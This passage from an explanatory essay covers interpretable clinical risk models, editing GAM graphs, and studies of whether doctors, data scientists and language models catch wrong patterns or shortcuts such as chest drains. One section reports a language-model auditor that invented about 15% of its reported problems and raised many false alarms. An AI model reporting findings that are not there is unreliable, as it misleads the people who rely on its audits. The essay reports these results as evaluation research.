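*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for making such edits, built by researchers at Georgia Tech, Microsoft and elsewhere. The program displays one graph at a time. The user can select part of the graph and drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise steadily, level it with its neighbours or set it to zero. One panel recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, either for all patients or only for those affected. Another logs every change with a comment and lets the user undo it.

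A third panel is meant to show overlapping variables. It compares the patients affected by an edit with all patients on every other variable and lists the variables that differ most first. For an asthma edit, the disease count would probably rank high, since an exact count is at least one for everybody with asthma. The user would see that the variables are related, but not that the sign of the asthma term is arbitrary.

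*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physician and three other team members used the program on a pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.853. They began with age, where the model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The team raised the risk for these patients to the level of slightly younger ones. In a sample of 5,000, the edit affected 28 people and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients. The correlation panel showed that those affected were disproportionately women. The team also replaced a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, because they feared that patients just below the jump might miss care they needed.

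For asthma, they removed the effect so that the model would treat asthma patients as having average risk. They called this conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk, and wrote that further experiments were needed to see whether the term required more adjustment. In the 2021 paper's hypothetical version of the same edit, the doctor raises the bar for patients with asthma from −0.2 to 0. If the doctor changes only that bar, the model would still predict slightly lower risk for asthma patients than for the rest, because centring leaves the bar for patients without asthma slightly above zero. Flattening the whole graph removes this gap.

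Zeroing the term also changes few decisions. Leaving the count aside, suppose doctors send home patients with a predicted risk below 1%. Zeroing the term raises an asthma patient's score by 0.20, which moves them over the cut-off only if their original risk was above about 0.82%. If asthma really raised the score by 0.56 at home, as in the earlier worked example, the right correction would be 0.76, which would move asthma patients with an original risk as low as 0.47% over the cut-off. Asthma patients whose original risk was between 0.47% and 0.82% would therefore still go home after the "conservative" edit.

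Data scientists disagree about when to edit a model. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try the program on a model of loan repayment. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and most dealt with them by changing the input variables. One thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that with such a program, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Five of the seven thought one odd-looking curve made sense, but two of those five flattened part of it anyway, one because other variables would cover the same information and the other to avoid penalizing people without debt.

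### How to check an edit

Accuracy on the original records cannot show whether a change to how the model treats asthma was right, because a correct estimate of home-care risk would not match the outcomes recorded there. Chang and colleagues found that removing race from the Florida model raised its error by only 0.1% overall but by 6.1% for Asian defendants. If removing asthma from the pneumonia model similarly raised error mostly among asthma patients, the hospital records would not reveal whether the repair was working or had made their predictions worse for every purpose.

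Wang and colleagues accept this and treat accuracy on existing data as secondary. Their accuracy panel is meant to catch accidents, such as an edit that ruins the model's predictions or harms one group. They argue that judging an edit requires measuring how the model performs in its intended use. They planned to do this with a different model, for sepsis in children, by adapting the edited version for a large hospital and following its effects over time. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues had likewise asked for at least a systematic study of any system in use.

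Developers can run some checks before a trial. The simplest is to take complete patient records, add asthma, raise the count by one, and see how the predicted risk changes. This would expose the failure in Model B, where zeroing the asthma term makes the problem worse. Developers could also list the asthma patients whose recommended place of care changes and ask doctors to review those cases. Neither check can establish how large the correction should be. That requires data on patients treated at home and the causal assumptions needed to use those data.

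### Switching asthma on and off in a neural network

The Pittsburgh researchers could probably have found the asthma pattern in their neural network by switching the asthma input on and off. This is a serious objection to the usual moral of the story, because it means that someone who thought to ask about asthma could have found the pattern without a transparent model.

However, the test can mislead if the analyst switches asthma on but leaves the disease count alone. The network then receives a record that no real patient could have, and nothing in its training determines how it should respond. The same test on Model B would give +0.10, suggesting that asthma raises the risk, whereas changing the disease count as well lowers the score by 0.10. The 1997 data have other linked inputs. Cooper and colleagues recorded each measured quantity both as a number and as a range, so a test of sodium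 level would have to change both. An average over all patients can also mislead if asthma raises the predicted risk for some and lowers it for others.

Caruana and colleagues do not discuss this test, but the team rejected the networks for fear of other patterns that nobody had noticed, and that reason also answers the objection. Once the rule learner had revealed the asthma pattern, anyone could check the network for it, but nobody had a list of the undiscovered patterns to check for.

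This reply is weak for single variables, because routinely testing every yes-or-no input would probably have turned up chronic lung disease and chest pain as well, without anyone having suspected them. Combinations are harder, since the 46 variables form 15,180 sets of three and a neural network can learn a separate effect for any of them. Testing the network covers only the changes the analyst thought to try. The GA2M has no three-variable effects, and its 56 graphs contain everything that goes into a prediction.

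Overlapping variables limit this advantage but don't remove it. The 56 graphs determine every prediction exactly, but a doctor has to read the asthma and count graphs together to learn how the model treats an asthma patient. To check single variables with either the sweep or the graphs, the doctor has to go through dozens of mostly unremarkable results and notice the one that is wrong.

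## Whether readers notice wrong patterns in a transparent model

To find a wrong pattern among dozens of graphs, a reader has to read the graph correctly, notice that something in it is wrong, and diagnose the cause. In the asthma case, it was easy to see that the condition lowered the risk score and that this contradicted medical knowledge. Diagnosis was harder, because the doctors suggested good care as the cause but the records cannot confirm it. Researchers have tested people's ability to read graphs more thoroughly than their ability to notice errors, and the results for noticing errors are worse.

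### Doctors reading risk graphs

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether doctors could check a GA2M before a hospital used it. Their model used MIMIC, the Boston intensive care records, to predict death in hospital. It had 68 graphs, half for single inputs and half for pairs. The researchers and their medical colleagues picked eight graphs, four that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. Twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department at University Hospital Münster watched a ten-minute video about such models and then worked through the eight graphs.

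The doctors were right 91% of the time when reading a risk off a graph or finding an input with a given risk. They also judged yes-or-no statements about each graph, such as whether risk was lower at 35 breaths a minute than at 30, and got 83% right, where guessing would give about 50%. They did about equally well on graphs that contradicted medical knowledge, so their expectations do not seem to have stopped them from seeing what a graph showed. Their median confidence rating was "certain", even though about one answer in six was wrong.

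The doctors also decided whether each graph should stay in the model, a task closer to catching an asthma term. They hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only graphs that matched what they knew.

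A doctor who kept a contradictory graph may therefore still have noticed the contradiction. The written comments add only a little more evidence. In the study, doctors looked at a contradictory graph 48 times and mentioned a conflict with medical knowledge in only four comments. But comments were optional, and the question on the form was about what made a graph hard to interpret, not whether it was wrong. The team that chose the graphs had also found it hard to decide which ones contradicted medical knowledge.

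### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues, including Caruana, tested more directly whether people notice faults, by planting some in a dataset. They gave 11 data scientists American census data on incomes in 1994, a model trained on the data, and a tool for displaying the model. Six had a GAM, and the other five had a model made of many decision trees, along with SHAP, which splits each prediction into contributions from the inputs.

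| What the researchers did | Data scientists who identified the problem |
|---|---|
| Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Asked how to improve the model, given 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |
| Changed the age of some high earners to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Cut working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Gave federal employees three duplicate labels | 1 of 11 |

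Most people succeeded when the question drew attention to the problem. They did much worse on the last four rows, where they were asked only how a variable related to income.

The altered ages are the closest match to a misleading clinical term. The researchers changed the age of 10% of people earning over $50,000 to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at 38. All 11 participants had to describe how age related to income, so they had reason to look at that graph, but seven did not identify the fault. The repeated education variable resembles the overlap between asthma and the disease count, since both divide one effect among several inputs.

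Eleven people are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the counts combine users of both tools. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing suspicious things about it or when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less.

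### Noticing a wrong prediction

A doctor who uses a finished model sees one patient and one prediction at a time. Four experiments with 3,800 members of the public suggest that showing the model's workings at that point can make errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple weighted-sum model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see the model's weights.

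People who saw a model with just two weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-variable model as a black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. In the first two experiments, with 2,000 participants, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment's odd layout, and the other two experiments were consistent with this. When 1,000 new participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, showing the weights made no clear difference. In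 the last experiment, with another 800 people, those who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated price, but this effect largely disappeared among those who were also warned that the layout was unusual.

These results apply only partly to the pneumonia model. The participants were not experts, and none of them had the task of checking a model before use. The weight on bathrooms was also reasonable for ordinary apartments, whereas the asthma term has the wrong sign for every asthma patient whom a doctor might send home.

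The researchers did something closer to that task when they designed the misleading apartment. They looked at the model's weights, saw how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and worked out where this would produce a bad prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box. Visible weights therefore helped the researchers look for failures, even though they hindered people who were trying to price an apartment.

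### Patterns that agree with medical belief

A reader needs some idea of what a graph should look like to notice that it is wrong. The asthma graph stood out because it contradicted what doctors expected. An error is much easier to miss when the graph shows an effect in the expected direction but of the wrong size.

The earlier worked example shows how large a hidden error can be. If the hospital sent 50% of asthma patients to intensive care instead of 80%, the asthma term would change sign but still understate asthma's effect at home:

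| | 80% in intensive care | 50% in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate in the records, with asthma | 10% | 13.75% |
| Death rate in the records, without asthma | 12% | 12% |
| Difference in risk score in the records | −0.20 | +0.16 |
| Difference in risk score at home | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| Amount by which the records understate it | 0.76 | 0.40 |

A doctor who saw +0.16 would probably approve the graph, since it shows asthma raising risk, as expected. But the error is still more than half as large as in the famous version. If care changed low risks by the same factors, an asthma patient with a predicted risk of 1% would have a risk of about 1.8% at home. The doctor could catch the error only by knowing roughly how much asthma should raise an untreated patient's risk.

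Some terms in the pneumonia model that look right could have this fault. Cancer raises the risk score, as doctors would expect, and Caruana and colleagues give several medical reasons for this. If doctors treated some cancer patients less aggressively, the term would also include the effect of that choice. There is no evidence that this happened, but the direction of the graph gives readers no reason to check.

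Expectations can also cause false alarms. The eight-variable apartment model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms because bedrooms were already a separate variable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's group suspect that some participants took this for a mistake. A doctor who sees a weight with an unexpected sign in a clinical model has the same difficulty, because the sign may come from overlapping variables rather than from a pattern that would harm patients.

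Asking doctors what direction and rough size of effect they expect before showing them a graph might help. In the apartment experiments, people who made their own estimates first were better at correcting the clear model's errors. But none of these studies tried this with a clinical model's graphs, and doctors may have little experience of what happens when patients they would normally admit are not admitted.

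### A model with 4,456 terms

The pneumonia model's 56 graphs fit on a few screens. The other model in the 2015 paper is much larger, with 3,956 variables for each patient, including test results, earlier visits, and summaries of doctors' notes. It predicts which patients will return to a hospital within 30 days of going home. American hospitals face financial penalties when their readmission rates are unusually high. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 195,901 patients and tested it on another 100,823. Its AUC was 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for LogitBoost and 0.7523 for logistic regression.

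The model has 4,456 terms. At one minute per graph, a doctor could read the pneumonia model in under an hour but would need about 74 hours for this one. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model this large. They discuss predictions for three patients and show the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most, which makes 18 graphs, or 0.4% of the total. They also look closely at age and comment on some of the visit counts.

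Even for these patients, six terms are far from a full explanation. One patient had a 92.6% predicted chance of returning, and the top six terms were drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects. Together they added 1.54 to the risk score. Moving from the average return rate of 8.9% to 92.6% takes an increase of about 4.9, so more than two thirds of the increase came from other terms. Caruana and colleagues say that six terms cannot fully describe a patient, and estimate that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to each patient.

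Sorting terms from those that raise a patient's risk the most to those that lower it the most would also hide a pattern like the one for asthma. A condition that wrongly lowered a patient's predicted risk would be near the bottom of the list, below the top six terms a doctor saw. A doctor worried about sending someone home too early would do better to start from the bottom.

For the model as a whole, the researchers suggest ranking terms by a mixture of measures. One is the drop in AUC when a term is removed, which would rank a rare condition low even if its graph was badly wrong. Another is the largest effect a term can have on any single patient, which is better suited to finding dangerous errors in small groups.

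Reading part of the model did reveal some odd patterns. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year had a lower risk of returning, although so many visits would normally suggest serious illness. The researchers attribute this to many of them being on dialysis and getting regular care at the hospital without being admitted. Newborn babies also had a low risk, perhaps because hospitals keep those who seem unwell. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test either.

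Readers can also interpret a suspicious label in a reassuring way. The third patient had an ordinary predicted risk of 8.7%, and one of the top six terms was "malignant adenomatous neoplasm". Caruana and colleagues describe this as a benign abdominal tumour, although "malignant" means the opposite. The term added only 0.03 to the risk score, so it barely affected the prediction. But as with the chest-pain variable in the pneumonia model, a readable graph did not prevent a mistake about what its input meant.

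### Language models as readers

A language model could look through thousands of graphs without tiring, and it has broad medical knowledge. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and a GAM trained on the pneumonia records. Their program converted each graph into a text list of ranges, with the value and error bars for each. GPT-4 described the graphs one at a time and then summarized its descriptions. Its instructions were to pay special attention to anything abnormal and to warn the user about it.

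In the group's follow-up paper, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models read 31 graphs from several datasets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 graphs. It recognized 11 of 12 graphs that only rose or only fell, but it also put 9 of 50 other graphs in that category, though most of those 9 nearly qualified. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

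A reader can find the right value on a graph and still misinterpret it. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old. It found the right value on the age graph, +0.29, and converted it into a 57.2% chance of death. They call this answer correct, but it leaves out the baseline. About 11% of the patients died, which puts the baseline near −2.1, so adding 0.29 gives a risk of about 14%.

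There is less evidence on whether readers notice wrong patterns. Bordt's group asked GPT-4 to look for surprises in the pneumonia model's creatinine graph. Its response noted that risk falls above a level of about 5, although high creatinine usually means worse health. It suggested that few patients had such high values, or that those patients received more aggressive treatment. One clinician rated the response as accurate and potentially useful. This test used only one graph and one rater, and the prompt told GPT-4 to look for something odd. Both explanations are sensible, but neither GPT-4 nor the clinician tested them.

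GPT-4's summary of the whole pneumonia model covers age, breathing rate, the number of diseases and several blood tests, but does not mention asthma. The researchers had told GPT-4 which variables mattered most to the predictions, so the summary was unlikely to include a small effect in a minority of patients. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn that the model had an asthma term.

If a language model flagged the asthma graph, this would be weak evidence that it could find new problems. Bordt and colleagues note that the pneumonia records have never been on the internet. However, papers describing the records are online, and the asthma story is one of the best-known examples in the field, so a language model could be repeating it.

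Researchers can test whether a reader notices a wrong pattern by reversing a graph. In data on the *Titanic*, women were much more likely to survive than men. Bordt's group swapped the values for the two sexes, and GPT-4 correctly described the altered graph and called the result counterintuitive. The group also inverted a model of iris flowers, using a well-known dataset that GPT-4 had seen in training. GPT-4 again described the altered model and recommended expert validation, but it did not identify the reversal. The researchers consider these tests far from conclusive. The tests show that GPT-4 was using the graphs it received, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would catch an unfamiliar error.

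A stronger test is to plant errors that no published paper describes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra this way. They trained eight models on a large stroke trial, including two explainable boosting machines, and made three flawed copies of each. The flaws were a group of patients with falsely low risk, a known risk factor with its effect reversed, and a sudden step in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It saw no graphs and could only submit invented patients and get predictions back.

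It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed models, nearly always listing it first. All three misses were on the model in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect, 0.29 on the log-odds scale, was the smallest they reversed. The asthma effect in the pneumonia records is even smaller, about −0.22, so a similar audit might well miss it.

The flaws were random, so GPT-6 Astra could not have remembered them from a paper. But the instructions named the three types of problem to look for, and a simple script written for those types found all 24 flaws. The study therefore does not show how well a language model finds problems that nobody has described to it.

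False alarms were common too. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems against the models, and 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real features that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something they could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, so somebody would still have to sort through its reports. It listed the most problems for the explainable boosting machines, an average of 22.5 per audit, probably because their curves consist of small steps.

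Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that a doctor would not expect, and tested them on patients who had joined the trial later. Of 601 such relationships in the models without planted flaws, 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. This test helps remove patterns that are just noise, but it would not remove the asthma pattern, which would hold up in later patients for as long as hospitals kept treating patients with asthma the same way.

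## Treatment and hospital signals found in deep clinical models

The pneumonia model had a graph for asthma because MediQual's staff recorded asthma as a separate item. A neural network that analyzes X-rays starts with the brightness of each pixel and learns its own features during training. These features have no names, so a doctor has no list of terms to check. Researchers have still found shortcuts in such networks, which are signals that predict the diagnosis in the training data because of the circumstances of care or recording rather than the disease itself. In most documented cases, the researchers already had a good idea of what to look for.

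### Recognizing the hospital from an X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% in NIH's, a difference the researchers attributed to sicker patients and more liberal labelling at Mount Sinai.

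A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. The combined figure is higher because in nearly three quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so recognizing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

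Zech's group suspected that a network could exploit this difference, and tested the idea by changing how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. They then tested the resulting networks on new patients from the same hospitals and on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
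|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap between the hospitals widened, the network did better on their patients and worse on Indiana's. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The original network, trained on all the data, had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the two networks trained on a single hospital's data. The AUC of 0.931 was therefore misleading, but pooling the two hospitals' data did not clearly make the network worse elsewhere.

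A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to the output, highlighted the metal token in the corner of the image, which technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

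The researchers did not foresee every signal. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers saw why this was so easy only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white.

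### Chest drains as a mark of treatment

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax and other conditions in the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and saw that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present.

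Chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax, appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictions were right 90% of the time with drains and 60% of the time without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

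This is the closest parallel to the asthma pattern. Both models were trained on patients whom doctors had already selected for care, and both can give a falsely low score to someone who needs that care and has not had it. The usual explanation for the asthma pattern is that later treatment lowered the death rate, whereas a drain is already in place when the technician takes the X-ray and shows that a doctor has made the diagnosis. Lasko and colleagues use the term "information leak" for training data that include information unavailable when doctors need the prediction, such as antibiotics already given for sepsis.

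A year before the 2019 study, Zech and colleagues had warned that a network might learn to detect chest drains instead of the pneumothorax, and they wrote that others had already noted how often drains appear in the NIH cases. The 2019 study added a measurement, but it does not isolate the effect of the drain. Oakden-Rayner's group also expected the labels to be more accurate for cases with drains, and better labels alone would raise the AUC for those cases.

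*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence. Earlier studies had found that networks that detect pneumothorax performed differently for men and women, and the two sexes also differed in how often they had chest drains. The performance gap was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains, but not when the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes. They suspected drains partly because of an automatic search for groups with many errors and partly because of earlier work.

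### The same drains in newer networks

More recent networks learn from X-rays paired with the radiologists' written reports. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them for the drain signal. On a precision-based score where random guessing gets 0 and perfect predictions get 1, five of the six networks scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on cases with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC below 0.5 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so its result doesn't show that it had learned to recognize the disease properly.

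Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They kept its image features fixed and trained simple classifiers on them. The AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without, a much smaller gap than in 2019.

However, the two gaps are not comparable. Pedersen's group also divided the patients without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain, so one group had a drain in every image and the other had none. A network that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both groups. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains.

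The drain labels are another problem, because the NIH dataset has none of its own and a later set of human labels covers only images with pneumothorax. For the other images, Pedersen's group used labels from a second network, which labelled 46% of them as having a drain. The group inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the researchers call the labels "not completely reliable".

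*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes another drain detector, which found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. Nobody checked the labels it then produced for the rest of the data. Some researchers set the proportion of cases with drains themselves instead of relying on natural data alone. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain.

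All these studies started from a signal that radiologists had known about since at least 2018.

### Covid-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some other researchers had wondered whether the networks were responding to arrows and other irrelevant marks.

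DeGrave's group trained networks in the same way, using 408 Covid-19-positive images from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 on it, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain it.

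Networks trained on the Spanish images, all from the Valencia region, also did well on their own data and poorly on the mixture of published and NIH images. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts when both kinds of image came from the same region.

To find out which image features the Covid-19 detectors used, the researchers first made heat maps. These highlighted the lungs in some images, but also left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the area around the shoulders. The researchers then trained generative networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and positive images into convincing negative ones. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often had different markers and borders too. The detectors reliably changed their diagnosis for the altered images, so the changes included most of the features they relied on.

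In the most convincing test, the researchers edited images by hand. Swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the negative image's risk score by 13.85 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the predicted odds of Covid-19 by about a million. The positive image's score fell by 5.63. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised its score by 6.57. Each change was larger than nearly all the changes from swapping or moving 1,000 random patches of the same size. For comparison, the asthma term in the pneumonia model is about −0.2.

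DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and part of what remained could have come from signals that both sets share, such as how patients stood. They did not measure the size of that part.

The group had thus suspected differences between the sources, but they needed the heat maps to identify shoulder position as one of them.

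### Signals in whole health records

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. It is a small version of the kind of network used in chatbots, with 2.2 million parameters. The team trained it on the records of 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a large British research study. Each record lists a person's diagnoses in order and their age at each one, along with their sex, weight, smoking and drinking. The diagnoses are named inputs, like asthma in the pneumonia data, but the network combines them into features without names.

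UK Biobank collected these diagnoses from hospitals, family doctors, disease registries and participants, but not every source was available for every person. Someone without hospital records is missing all the diagnoses that only hospitals make. Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates that average ten times higher in people who already have another hospital diagnosis. Septicaemia, or blood poisoning, comes from hospital records in 93% of cases, and its predicted rate is eight times higher in people with any other hospital data.

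Part of this difference may be real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be less healthy. Shmatko's group accept that some associations may arise because one disease leads to another, but think others come from gaps in the data. Someone whose hospital records are missing could therefore get a falsely low predicted risk of septicaemia.

The researchers found the pattern while checking for biases. They knew the source of each diagnosis, information the network lacked, and compared the network's predictions before and after a person's first hospital entry. Two general-purpose tools also showed traces of the pattern. On a map of the network's learned codes for diseases, some clusters matched the source of the records. SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, showed that diseases had more influence on others from the same source.

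The network was also tested on the records of 1.9 million Danes, the closest thing to a test without the gaps in the British data. Its average AUC was 0.67 there, compared with 0.69 on later British data. This small drop suggests that most of the network's ability to rank people carries over to another country. But the Danish data also lacked information on smoking, drinking and weight, so the drop does not measure the effect of the recording pattern. AUC also does not show whether the predicted rates are too low for people with missing records.

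UK Biobank data can mislead a model in a second, similar way. The study recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70. Because participants had to be alive to join, recorded deaths start abruptly at recruitment, and Shmatko and colleagues warn that a model may attribute the rise to unrelated information that staff collected on the same day.

Lasko and colleagues object to calling the use of such signals cheating. Radiologists also want to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and Lasko and colleagues see no reason for a model to ignore that information if it can infer it. This is fair when the information means the same thing in use as it did in training. A network that sorts X-rays taken after treatment could reasonably use the presence of a drain, just as a model that predicts deaths under usual care could reasonably use asthma. Problems arise when doctors apply either model to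 patients who have not been treated.

### How far each method can see

Testing a model at another hospital can expose a problem even when nobody suspects a particular signal, as it did with the Covid-19 detectors. But it reveals only signals that differ between hospitals. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a network that relies on drains may do equally well at a new hospital. A model that relies on asthma may too, if hospitals everywhere treat asthma with similar care. DeGrave's group found that networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so these could serve as shortcuts that an outside test would miss.

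Labelling a subgroup gives the clearest measure of the damage, as it did for drains, but someone has to identify the subgroup first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate this step by clustering the pneumothorax cases by the network's features. Drains appeared in 17% of images in one high-error cluster and 84% in one low-error cluster, a difference that a person would have a good chance of noticing. The method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where metal implants were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such searches may fail because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation between images, so the features may not separate the images that cause errors.

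Heat maps can reveal a signal that nobody had thought of if it lies somewhere surprising, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray. A chest drain is harder to spot as a problem because it lies close to where a doctor would look for the pneumothorax itself, so a highlighted patch there could look reassuring. Generated images are more informative because they show what changes as well as where. But DeGrave's generative networks learned the differences between two sets of images rather than how the detector worked, so the researchers had to check separately that the detector responded to those differences.

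Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used a method that does not require naming a signal. They first predicted each X-ray diagnosis from the patient's earlier discharge summaries, without the image. They then paired patients who had the condition with patients who did not but whose summaries gave nearly the same predicted probability. A network that relied only on patient history inferred from the image could not distinguish between the patients in a pair. Performance fell substantially on these pairs.

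They also tried keeping all the patients and giving each one a weight, so that history no longer predicted the diagnosis:

$$w = \frac{P(Y)}{P(Y \mid C)}$$

Here *Y* is whether the patient has the condition and *C* is the probability estimated from the notes. If 5% of all patients have a condition and the estimate for one patient is 20%, that patient gets a weight of 0.25 if they have it and about 1.19 if they do not. Performance also fell with this method, but by less.

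The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that high-risk patients without the condition may simply have X-rays that are harder to read. Even if the networks do depend on patients' histories, the test cannot show whether they do so through a drain, a scanner or a marker.

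## Tests of detection when features are learned

The final layer of many networks resembles the pneumonia model. It multiplies each learned feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a risk score. But the network may spread the effect of one condition over several unnamed features.

Suppose a network reads doctors' notes, and three of its features respond to asthma. The table compares patients who are alike except that some have asthma:

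| Learned feature | Shift in patients with asthma | Weight in the final layer | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.18 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.28 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | −0.20 |

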